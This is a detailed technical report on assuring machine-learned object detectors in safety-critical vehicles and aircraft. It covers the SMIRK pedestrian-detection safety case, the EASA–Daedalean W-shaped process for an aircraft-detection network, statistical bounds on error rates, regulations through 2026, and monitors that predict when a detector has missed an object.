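- Within 80 metres, it may produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image.
- It must place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position and process at least ten images a second.

A car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range.

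### Six stages and 34 pieces of evidence

The group organised its work with AMLAS, the University of York method that Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021. AMLAS divides the assurance of a learned component into six stages, each ending in a written argument.

| Stage | What the developers must argue | Main evidence for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The right safety requirements apply to the component | Hazard workshop, system description |
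| Requirements | The measurable limits capture those requirements | Formal review by the partner organisations |
| Data | The images are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Generation scripts, statistical checks |
| Learning | The developers chose and trained the model sensibly | Development log, internal tests |
| Verification | The model meets the limits on images it has never seen | Independent tests |
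| Deployment | The model still meets them inside the whole system | Simulated drives, log of known errors |

AMLAS prescribes 34 documents and data sets, lettered from A to HH. It also supplies a template for each argument, drawn as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The top box contains a claim, called a goal. Lines lead down to sub-goals that together should establish it, and the lowest boxes point to evidence such as a test report. Boxes at the side record context, assumptions and justifications.

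The method covers only the learned component. The scoping template includes the assumption that engineers have correctly derived the component's safety requirements from the vehicle's. The argument for this assumption belongs in the vehicle's own safety case. For SMIRK, the assumption is based on the hazard workshop.

### How the group set the input check

The input check is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. It rebuilds familiar images well but unfamiliar ones badly, so SMIRK rejects a detection if the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004. At roughly that threshold, the check rejected as many images from the validation set (development data kept for tuning) as there were true outliers in it.

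Equal numbers do not guarantee that the check rejects the right images. With 60 outliers in the set, a check that rejected 50 of them and 10 pedestrians would also satisfy the rule.

The group first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This worked well for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but the background outweighed the difference between a pedestrian and a cone. They then gave it only the contents of the detector's box, stretched to a standard shape. The check still could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, probably because the training data contained few close-up images. The group therefore turned it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

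SMIRK also follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly": after rejecting an object once, it ignores that object for good. A pedestrian rejected in one image therefore stays rejected in the next, a tenth of a second later. Since SMIRK brakes as soon as a detection passes, the first check decides whether it brakes for that person.

### What the verification found

Engineers from Infotiv, a partner company that had not developed the model, tested it on 208,884 images of the verification figures and shapes.

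| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With input check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed detections within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections. The developers had set its confidence threshold at 0.448 to meet the limit on the validation images, but it still mistook new shapes for pedestrians. Some of the detections counted as false were boxes around children that overlapped the correct box too little. With the input check, SMIRK rejected every cube and pyramid.

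Within 80 metres, the check removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 missed detections, about nine for each false detection removed. The group could justify this trade-off from its hazard analysis, because a driver can compensate for a missed pedestrian but not for ghost braking. A vehicle without a driver would need a different trade-off.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all the requirements. However, their results table gives the limit for the five-image sequences as 3%, while the requirement allows only 1%. With the input check, SMIRK exceeds 1% and so fails the requirement as written. This also shows that the misses cluster, because only about 0.4% of sequences would contain two or more if the misses were scattered at random among the images.

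### The groups with the weakest scores

SMIRK scored lowest on pedestrians partly outside the camera's view. With the check, it missed them in 226 of 1,031 images, or 22%. The group had expected this, since detectors are known to struggle with partly hidden people, and recorded it in the log of known errors. SMIRK missed children in 24% of images when they were more than 80 metres away, where the limits no longer apply, but in only 0.81% when they were within 50 metres.

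Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome group and analyse them separately. Closer to the car, though, SMIRK did worse on the road worker. He is the only man in the verification data, so the results for male pedestrians all come from him. The input check raised his missed detections from 54 to 2,600, but added only 203 for the boy and 13 for the woman. All these additional misses occurred within 50 metres. The worker appears in about a third of the images at that range, so the check rejected him in 8% to 9% of them. SMIRK meets the 7% limit, which applies to the average over all pedestrians, but another requirement is that it identify people regardless of appearance.

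*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a rare road sign, which lies inside a car's operational design domain but outside what its detector has learned. The same is true of SMIRK's road worker, because the training data included nobody dressed like him. An autoencoder trained on the same three figures as the detector cannot tell such a person from an object outside the domain.

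The car's speed affects how much this matters. The check caused additional misses only within 50 metres. Below 45 km/h, the decisive first check of a person standing in the road takes place within that range, but at 70 km/h it takes place about 78 metres away.

### Simulated drives

The group also tested the complete system in 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian and 13 towards a shape, then repeated them all with the numerical settings varied by up to 10%. SMIRK never braked for a shape. In the 25 original pedestrian drives, it always braked at the first possible moment, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the person started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, which had hardly slowed when it hit them. Both drives counted as passes because the requirement is to brake, not to avoid the collision.

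The road worker appeared in four of the 25 drives, or eight with the repeats. If the check rejected him in 8% of encounters, SMIRK would still pass eight independent drives about half the time. These tests were therefore unlikely to show whether the weakness in single images affects braking.

Six figures and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs, so the 25 drives cannot cover every pair of conditions, contrary to what Borg and colleagues say. For instance, the road worker never walked straight towards the car or straight away from it.

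### One branch of the argument

The safety case includes the following branch, in which the indented claims support the one above them:

- The detector meets its safety requirements within the operational design domain.
  - It identifies pedestrians when a collision is less than four seconds away.
    - It stays within every numerical limit.
      - People who did not develop the detector tested it.
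      - The test results are within the limits.
      - The verification images represent the operational design domain well enough.
      - The test platform represents the platform on which the system will run.

All four claims at the bottom of the argument must hold. The testers' independence is well supported because a different company did the work. The claim about the results depends on the verification table and fails at the five-image limit. The group would have to reduce the wrongful rejections or justify a limit of 3% to fix this.

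All the pedestrians in the images are copies of three figures, so the claim about the images is weaker than their large number suggests. The data requirements call for every type of pedestrian in the domain, but the group took its list of types from the simulator's catalogue, which has no girls and no female road workers. The images can therefore meet the requirement without including either, but the claim would fail on a real country road.

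The group also checked the balance of ages. Children make up 12.5% of the whole data set, close to their 12% share of pedestrian deaths in Sweden, but none of the training images shows a child. The good results for the boy at close range suggest that the lack of children in the training images did little harm to the detector.

The claim about the platform holds almost automatically, because SMIRK runs in the same simulator that produced the test images. For a real car, it would be one of the hardest claims to support. Hawkins and colleagues include this claim in their template but do not develop it.

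### Objections and replies

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that simulated data limit the case, especially for objects that are not pedestrians. Every object in the simulator is scripted, and the scenery hardly changes apart from the clouds. All the pedestrians share one radar signature, and all the shapes share a simple spherical one. The group accepts that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. Some of its members had earlier found that very similar scenarios could lead to considerably different results in two simulators.

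They reply that the requirements would probably carry over to a real vehicle, while the data and deployment stages would change most. They also point out that industry paid for half the project and considered it relevant. This is evidence that the method is useful, but not that SMIRK's error rates would hold on a road.

Another objection is to the limits themselves. The 93% comes from an example that Hawkins and colleagues included in the AMLAS guidance only as an illustration. Borg and colleagues reused it to allow comparison with earlier research, and they say a feasibility analysis and the system tests confirmed it. Those tests can show whether SMIRK reaches 93%, but not whether that is safe enough.

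AMLAS calls for an explicit system-level criterion of acceptable risk, which could be based on the performance of an existing system. SMIRK's requirement to brake "if and only if" a collision is imminent contains no such number. Suppose the criterion allowed SMIRK to fail to brake in one of every 100 imminent collisions, and the detector missed pedestrians in 7% of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a pedestrian in five images in a row, or half a second, is 0.07⁵, about one in 600,000. If the detector instead misses the same 7% of people in every image, SMIRK fails in seven of 100 collisions. With the same miss rate, SMIRK could therefore easily meet the criterion or fail seven times as often as it allows.

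It is also unclear how much confidence the whole argument deserves. A diagram shows which claims depend on which, but not how likely each is to be true. If an assessor were 95% sure of each of the six stages, and the doubts were independent, confidence in all six would be 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

Borg and colleagues rely on openness to answer such doubts. Outsiders can trace every claim to its evidence and so find problems such as the mismatch between 1% and 3%. However, the group removed most traces of who had contributed what because the companies feared liability, and it accepts that this weakens the work. Checking a case by hand is also laborious, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that few tools exist to automate AMLAS tasks such as managing evidence.

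The case leaves out deliberate attacks altogether, because ISO 21448, which the group followed, does not cover them.

### Standards and rules in 2025 and 2026

The SMIRK group worked without a dedicated standard for AI in road vehicles, which was still in preparation. ISO published one in 2024 as ISO/PAS 8800, for use alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to software that estimates a battery's charge. There, the learned model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while conventional software remains under ISO 26262 even when it is part of an AI system. In SMIRK, the detector and the autoencoder would fall under ISO/PAS 8800 and the time-to-collision calculation under ISO 26262.

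According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving the requirements for the AI from sources that include the safety requirements assigned to it, a definition of its possible inputs, and weaknesses found during operation. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the standard assumes developers have already done the hardest step, which is converting the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that this has not happened for Level 3 systems, which let the driver look away from the road but may ask them to take over. SMIRK's 93% figure was likewise not derived from an acceptable risk for the vehicle.

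The American standard UL 4600 addresses attacks more directly. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) reports that the standard lists vulnerability to adversarial inputs as a challenge and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. A safety case that omits attacks, as SMIRK's does, would probably need an additional argument. The paper compares these and other standards and concludes that they do not fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks.

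Safety cases are also becoming a legal requirement. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, which are likely to include Japan, South Korea and the EU members, and they accept each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, Canada and China, each of which decides whether to adopt it. The secretary of the UN working party expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

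Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the drafts, which require manufacturers to present a safety case and show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An authority or assessor reviews the case, and manufacturers must keep monitoring the vehicles once they are in use. The rules cover Level 3 and above, so SMIRK, which is at Level 1 because it only assists a driver, would not need such a case.

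The UN drafts also require manufacturers to demonstrate that their simulations and tests are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. An amendment proposed in June 2026, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would make them document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. For a system like SMIRK, the manufacturer would have to defend the claim about the test platform. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but cautioned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

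In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to document a "safety concept" and to state that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. It lists false and missed detections as possible causes of hazards, even when no component is faulty. A risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall, for occupants and other road users, than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. That definition applies to the whole vehicle and sets no error rate for a detector.

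## EASA and Daedalean: assurance of a detector that spots other aircraft

Civil aviation authorities set numerical limits on failures, with stricter limits for failures that have worse consequences. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops software for autonomous flight, studied how a learned detector could meet such limits. They ran two joint projects between July 2019 and May 2021. The first report, published in 2020, used a system that guides aircraft to a runway as its example, and the second, published in 2021, used a camera system that detects other aircraft. The projects produced a development method for learned software, the W-shaped process, which EASA used in its later guidance. The method can support an error rate for single images, but the risk of collision depends on whether the detector misses the same aircraft in many consecutive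 images.

### Looking out for other aircraft

TCAS, the collision-warning equipment on airliners, detects only aircraft that carry compatible equipment. Many gliders, light aircraft and drones have none, so pilots have to look out for them. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), an extended edition of the 2021 report, describes a camera system meant to supplement TCAS by finding such aircraft.

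A camera on the aircraft's nose takes 12-megapixel images. Conventional software cuts each image into about 54 tiles of 512 by 512 pixels and passes them to a neural network. The network draws a box around each flying object and classifies it, for example as a fixed-wing aircraft, a helicopter or a drone. In one of the report's images, a helicopter takes up only a single pixel.

The tracker, also conventional software, confirms a track only if later detections match the first one, and it can extrapolate the track across frames where the network misses the object. The system outputs only confirmed tracks, each with an estimated time to collision. The designers limited the learned part to single images so that they could use established methods to analyse everything that depends on time.

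The system is designed for daylight and good visibility, at least 300 feet above the ground. It could either advise a pilot or feed a fully autonomous flight computer. Cima and colleagues rate how severe each kind of failure would be in the two uses:

| Failure | Advising a pilot | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| System stops and gives a warning, no aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Minor |
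| System stops without warning, no aircraft on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| System stops without warning, aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Misleading output without warning, aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

For the class of aeroplane assumed in the project, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. A detector that misses an approaching aircraft in every frame has the same effect as a system that has stopped working without warning.

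The milder ratings in the middle column depend on pilots staying as alert to traffic as they would be without the system. The Tempe crash gives reason to doubt that they will, and EASA (2026) itself warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

### Why line-by-line tracing fails

In conventional avionics, engineers break an aircraft's requirements down into requirements for each system and then for each piece of software. They write code to meet these requirements and record which code and tests belong to each one. The software standard DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C, is built around this record. For example, the traffic system must suppress its output below 300 feet, so a line in the program compares the height with 300. A reviewer can find that line, and tests at 299 and 301 feet exercise both outcomes.

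No line of code implements the requirement to detect a helicopter against a dark forest, because the network's response comes from millions of weights set during training. In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, a Daedalean report for the FAA, Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) point out that nobody can inspect or understand these weights one by one.

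Training also differs from compiling, the step that turns conventional source code into machine instructions. The second report, as quoted in Aviation Today's *Second EASA Joint Report Explains Key Elements* (2021), states that everything in the training process influences the result, including the data, the software libraries and the specialised hardware. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE also found existing standards inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems, according to Warwick's account of their joint 2021 "statement of concerns" in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*.

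### The W-shaped process

Engineers draw the conventional development process as a V. The left side runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right side runs up through tests of the code, the system and the aircraft. The W-shaped process keeps both sides and adds data, training and the checks on them in the middle.

**Data requirements.** The developers derive the network's requirements from what the whole system must achieve. They then define the conditions the network will encounter, such as altitude, location, time of day, and the brightness and contrast of the images. The data must cover these conditions and also contain them in roughly the proportions expected in service. For the runway system, Balduzzi and colleagues divided the possible aircraft positions into 1,000 boxes and found that about 700 contained data. The empty boxes corresponded to dangerous flight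 situations, where data is hard to collect.

**Training.** Before training starts, the developers decide which network designs to try, how to measure error and how to choose the best candidate. They use one set of images to train the candidates and a second, the validation set, to compare them. They keep a third set, the test set, out of both steps, because if they kept adjusting the network until it did well on the test images, its score would no longer predict its performance on new images.

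After training, the developers run the chosen network on the test set and study its individual failures as well as its average error. They also examine which parts of an image the network relies on. Cima and colleagues show a network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. It had learned from pictures of the Robinson R66, whose rotor sits on a cone-like part. Examining image regions this way works better for false detections than for missed ones, because there is no bounding box to examine when the network misses an object.

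**Checks on the flight hardware.** Developers usually train the network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on smaller ones in the aircraft. They may remove some of its weights or store them with fewer digits. If the detection threshold is 0.50 and rounding lowers the confidence for a distant aircraft from 0.503 to 0.497, the detector no longer reports it. The developers therefore have to measure the converted network's error again, along with its running time and memory use.

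The middle of the W ends with an independent check of whether the data met their requirements and whether the developers used each set only for its intended purpose. The system then returns to the conventional process for verification against the original requirements.

### How far test results carry over to service

A test measures errors on the test images, but the safety assessment needs the error rate on images that the network has yet to see. A generalisation bound limits the difference between the two. In the form that Balduzzi and colleagues give, it is

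P(*E*ₒᵤₜ − *E*ᵢₙ < ε) > 1 − δ,

where *E*ᵢₙ is the error measured during development and *E*ₒᵤₜ is the average error over all the conditions of intended use. The margin ε is the most by which the second may exceed the first, and δ is the risk of having drawn such an unrepresentative sample that the guarantee fails.

For a finished detector and *n* independent test images, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple margin for the miss rate. If the developers chose the detector from *M* candidates using the same images, the margin is

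ε = √(ln(*M*/δ) / 2*n*).

With one candidate detector, 10,000 images and a 5% risk, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. A detector that missed 10% of aircraft in the test would miss at most 11.2% in service, provided the test images represent the conditions in service. If the developers had picked the best of 100 candidates on the test set, the margin would grow only to 1.9 points.

A guarantee is harder to get from the training images. Training selects one network from all those its weights could describe, so a bound of this kind has to cover every one of them. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible versions. With a million training images, the margin comes to about 333 percentage points, which makes the guarantee useless because no detector can miss more than 100% of aircraft. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 111 billion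 images.

Trained networks usually do far better than such bounds guarantee. Researchers have tightened the bounds by using facts about the trained network, such as how much it can be compressed without losing accuracy, but the results are still weak. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a guarantee of just over 5% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for a network that scored 65%.

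They therefore recommend taking the guarantee from a large test set and using the other kind of bound mainly to detect networks that are too complex for their data. They illustrate this with the network that locates the runway's edges and corners in an image, measuring each error as a multiple of the uncertainty the network predicted. With a million test images, the average error in service would be within about 0.03 of the measured average, with a one in ten million risk that the guarantees fail. They did not have a million test images and assumed for the example that their validation results would hold. Collecting that many would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, at six images a second, and 20 annotators would need about six weeks to label them.

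Even this example has two weaknesses. First, Balduzzi and colleagues left out one runway because its errors were biased in one direction, probably for lack of training data. A bound on the average error would not protect an aircraft landing there. Second, images taken a sixth of a second apart are hardly independent. If an approach lasts three minutes, the million images come from only about 930 approaches. In the worst case, where the error stays the same throughout each approach, the margin grows from 0.03 to almost 1.

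### Ten frames with the same aircraft

Dependence between frames matters even more when engineers convert a miss rate per image into the risk of missing an aircraft altogether, as they would have to do for pedestrians with SMIRK. A detector that misses 10% of aircraft in single frames has a 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, chance of missing an approaching aircraft in all ten frames where it is visible, if the misses are independent. The chance is 10% if haze causes all the misses and the detector detects nothing in haze.

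Most real cases would lie between these extremes. In every row of the table below, the detector misses 10% of aircraft per frame on average, and only the influence of haze differs.

| Encounters in haze | Missed frames in haze | Missed frames in clear air | Aircraft missed in all ten frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze has no effect | 10% | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 20% | 50% | 0% | 1 in 5,120 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.1% | 1 in 29 |
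| 10% | 100% | 0% | 1 in 10 |

A test on shuffled single images would give all four rows the same score. At one frame a second, the ten frames last ten seconds. In that time, two light aircraft flying head-on at 120 knots each get about 1.2 kilometres closer to each other.

The tracker makes the task harder, because one detection is not enough to confirm a track. If it needs four detections in the ten frames, the risk rises from one in ten billion to about one in 110,000, assuming misses are independent. But once a track is confirmed, a tracker that extrapolates can maintain it through a short run of misses.

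Cima and colleagues recognise the problem and describe two kinds of error. The first is an isolated glitch that changing a single pixel might fix, so the detector will probably get the next frame right. The second occurs in conditions that are inherently difficult or that the training data hardly covered, so the detector is likely to get the next frame wrong too. They want developers to reduce the second kind as far as possible and to measure errors separately for different parts of the operating conditions.

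Splitting the results by haze would show the difference between the rows. But the remaining misses would be independent only if haze were their only shared cause, and a low sun or a white aircraft against a cloud could be another. The same haze would also affect a second camera of the same type.

Testers can avoid the assumption by counting whole encounters. By the rule of three, however, supporting a miss rate of one in ten billion would take 30 billion encounters without a complete miss, so any claim at that level has to rest on an argument about independence. Outsiders cannot examine that argument for the traffic detector because EASA and Daedalean removed the analysis of the tracker, the fault tree and the assigned assurance levels from the public report for confidentiality. The FAA report on the runway system includes measurements of how long errors persist, but it concerns a different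 task.

### Is the process sufficient?

When EASA published the first report in 2020, it called the W-shaped cycle a "key enabler" for approving machine learning in safety-critical applications. A year later, Cima and colleagues went further and concluded that EASA's draft guidance and the flexibility of the certification process were together enough for companies to submit their first applications. Balduzzi and colleagues, who applied the W-shaped process to the runway system and flew the system in Florida, argue that the process leads to performance guarantees for a system with learned parts. Daedalean wrote the FAA report, co-wrote the other two and planned to sell both systems, so it had an interest in that conclusion.

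The second report also lists what the process did not yet cover, including retraining after approval, systems that continue to learn in service, and how far to reduce the evidence required for less critical uses. Retraining matters because a retrained network has new weights and may make new errors. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, still saw technical obstacles to using machine learning in safety-critical aircraft systems.

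Some engineers prefer not to rely on assurance of the network at all. A 2017 standard from the American body ASTM describes an alternative for drones, in which a simple, well-verified monitor checks a complex function and switches to a safe backup when necessary. Researchers have applied this idea to a learned system that steers a taxiing aircraft along the centreline. The monitor compares the network's output with satellite and inertial navigation and with a conventional vision program, and can stop the aircraft.

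Cima and colleagues accept this design where it is possible but reject it as a general substitute for assuring the network. A monitor that could detect when the network had missed an aircraft would have to find the aircraft itself, so it would be about as complex as the network. An aircraft in flight also cannot simply stop. Their objection is convincing for a camera used to detect aircraft without transponders, because there may be no simpler instrument on board that can detect them. But a second kind of sensor, such as radar, is still needed if the network's misses have shared causes. Collision avoidance in delivery drones raises the same issue.

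EASA and Daedalean include their own monitor, which checks for out-of-distribution images, such as those with too little contrast. Like SMIRK's input check, it cannot find missed objects, and an ordinary-looking image can still contain an aircraft that the detector misses.

### Rules and approvals at the end of 2026

EASA has developed its guidance in a series of concept papers. The first, in April 2021, covered AI that assists people. Issue 2, in March 2024, added AI that cooperates with people and makes some decisions under their supervision. The proposed Issue 3, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). A fully autonomous version of the traffic detector would come under this category.

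Concept papers are non-binding guidance. Formal rulemaking began on 10 November 2025 with proposal NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA wrote it in response to the European Union's AI Act and intends it as a framework it can extend to other areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

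SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing the industry standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, and it has taken much longer than planned. In 2021, Balduzzi and colleagues expected it by the end of 2022. In August 2025, when EUROCAE opened a draft for public comment, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027.

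Daedalean applied for approval of its traffic detector in December 2021, without waiting for the standard. In April 2022 the FAA and EASA each issued a document setting out the special certification questions the detector raised. At the time, Daedalean hoped to have it certified in 2023 at assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels. It hoped to follow this in 2024 with level B certification for an emergency landing system that would control the aircraft directly. EASA's account of its AI work for a September 2026 conference covers the guidance, the rule proposal and its research. It mentions no approved vision system based on machine learning, though it was not meant as a list of approvals.

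## Monitors that predict when a detector has missed an object

Cima and colleagues objected that a monitor able to notice a missed aircraft would itself have to detect the aircraft. Several groups have since tried the easier task of estimating whether a detector has probably missed something in a frame, without identifying the object or its location. For example, a miss is likely in a crowded or blurred scene, even if the monitor cannot tell which person the detector overlooked. The best of these monitors work well on images that resemble their training data, but on the road, where dangerous misses are rare, they would still raise far more false alarms than true ones.

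### Checking a detector against a general vision model

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor called KGFP to flag images in which the YOLOv8 detector has missed a person. The monitor compares two descriptions of the same image. One consists of the values that YOLOv8 computes on its three grids. The other comes from DINO, a general vision model that learned from unlabelled images and condenses each image into 768 numbers. Both models stay fixed, and only the part that connects them learns. For each image, the monitor works in three steps:

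1. It merges the values from the three grids and combines them with DINO's description.
2. One small network condenses the result into 64 numbers, and another condenses DINO's description into 64 numbers.
3. It treats the two lists, *a* and *b*, as arrows and computes the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If each arrow had two numbers instead of 64, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a cosine of 0. KGFP accepts an image if the cosine is above 0.843, or an angle of less than about 33 degrees.

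Training makes the vectors point in the same direction for images in which YOLOv8 detected every person, and in different directions for other images. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that this design fails safely because two random vectors in 64 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so meaningless values would trigger the alarm. However, an unfamiliar image will not necessarily produce random values.

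The images came from COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. The group labelled an image unsafe if YOLOv8 missed at least one person. It counted a person as found if a box with a confidence of at least 0.5 overlapped the true box with an IoU of at least 0.5. Missing one spectator in a crowd therefore counts the same as missing the only pedestrian on a road. The group used 64,115 images for training and tuning, and tested the monitor on another 2,693 containing 10,777 people.

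The monitor was trained and tuned on images that YOLOv8 had also been trained on. Detectors usually make fewer mistakes on their training images, so the monitor may have learned from too few failures, or from unrepresentative ones.

The group set the threshold so that the monitor would wrongly reject 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone. The table shows the share of people that the detector found in the images each monitor accepted. The last column is an average over cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather.

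| Monitor | Familiar photographs | Unfamiliar styles |
|---|---|---|
| None (accepts every image) | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| KNN: distance from the nearest training images | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| ViM: departure from the main patterns in the training images | 65.5% | 32.4% |
| Classifier using DINO alone | 69.1% | 30.0% |
| KGFP | 84.5% | 34.2% |

On familiar photographs, KGFP cut the share of missed people in accepted images from 35.7% to 15.5% by rejecting some images. It did not detect any more people, and on a road, a vehicle would still have to avoid the people in the rejected images. The result tables do not give the share of images rejected, but it was probably large, since YOLOv8 missed about 3,850 people in the 2,693 images.

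KNN and ViM learned only from images in which the detector missed nothing, whereas KGFP also learned from labelled failures. Zimmermann and colleagues accept that the DINO classifier, which used the same labels as KGFP, is a fairer comparison. When they kept KGFP's combined features but replaced the angle with an ordinary classifier, the result was still 83.7%. The angle therefore adds less than one percentage point, and most of the gain comes from combining the two models and training on labelled failures.

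The paper's conclusion gives the 85% figure for unfamiliar domains too, but the average in its results is 34.2%. In bad weather, the unfamiliar condition that matters most for vehicles, KGFP raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%. ViM and KNN did better than KGFP on sketches. KGFP also requires running DINO alongside the detector, and the paper leaves the resulting delay to future work.

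### What the scores measure

Suppose a detector misses an object in 100 of 1,000 frames. A made-up monitor might perform as follows at two thresholds:

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures caught | 80 of 100 (80%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| False alarm rate | 90 of 900 (10%) | 360 of 900 (40%) |
| Share of frames accepted | 830 of 1,000 (83%) | 545 of 1,000 (55%) |
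| Accepted frames with a miss | 20 of 830 (2.4%) | 5 of 545 (0.9%) |

The false alarm rate is the share of sound frames that the monitor flags, not the share of alarms that are false. In the last two rows, the strict threshold leaves fewer errors but also accepts fewer inputs, so the vehicle has to do without the detector in almost half of all frames.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarises a monitor's performance across all possible alarm thresholds. Testers plot the share of failures caught against the false alarm rate and measure the area below the line. The AUC equals the probability that the monitor gives a higher alarm score to a randomly chosen failed frame than to a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1. KGFP scored 0.929 on familiar photographs and 0.803 on the unfamiliar styles, compared with 0.543 and 0.689 for KNN.

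### Reading the detector's own activations

Other monitors use only the detector's activations, the values that its layers compute for each image, without a second vision model. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) uses activations from four layers of a camera-based detector to predict whether it has missed any vehicle or person in the frame. Early layers respond to fine detail and later ones to whole objects, and the monitor learns how much weight to give each layer. Unlike KGFP, *LFA* takes its training labels from images that the detector had not trained on.

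LFA was tested on KITTI and on BDD100K, a larger and more varied driving dataset, with two detectors: Faster R-CNN and DETR, which RT-DETR builds on. The table gives the AUC for LFA and two simpler monitors.

| Dataset and detector | Confidence scores only | Last layer only | LFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
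| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 |

LFA has the highest AUC in every row, but AUC covers all thresholds and a vehicle uses only one. With DETR on KITTI, LFA missed 21% of the failures at its chosen threshold, while the monitor that read only the last layer missed 6%. With Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, LFA missed 3%. Its AUC there was 0.716, so it must have flagged at least a quarter of the frames without failures, because a lower false alarm rate at that threshold would have given a higher AUC.

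*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) applies the idea to lidar and tracks changes over time. For each frame, the monitor summarises the detector's activations using statistics such as the mean and maximum. A small network then processes the summaries from four frames spanning 1.5 seconds, so that it can detect gradual changes such as a car disappearing behind a lorry. A frame counts as a failure if the detector misses any road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side.

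The detector's confidence predicted misses worse than chance here, with an AUC of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, and so have a higher top confidence score. An object that the detector has missed completely has no confidence score.

Using four frames instead of one raised the AUC from 0.686 to 0.704. The false alarm rate was still high:

| Share of failures caught | False alarm rate |
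|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

The detector failed in 918 of the 6,019 test frames. To catch 95% of these failures, TRIM would raise about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones. About 18% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 15% if alarms were raised at random. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present TRIM as one source of evidence among several.

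### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Out-of-distribution monitors, such as SMIRK's input check and the image monitor in the EASA and Daedalean project, need no examples of detector failures. However, they can flag inputs that the detector handles correctly and miss errors on familiar inputs.

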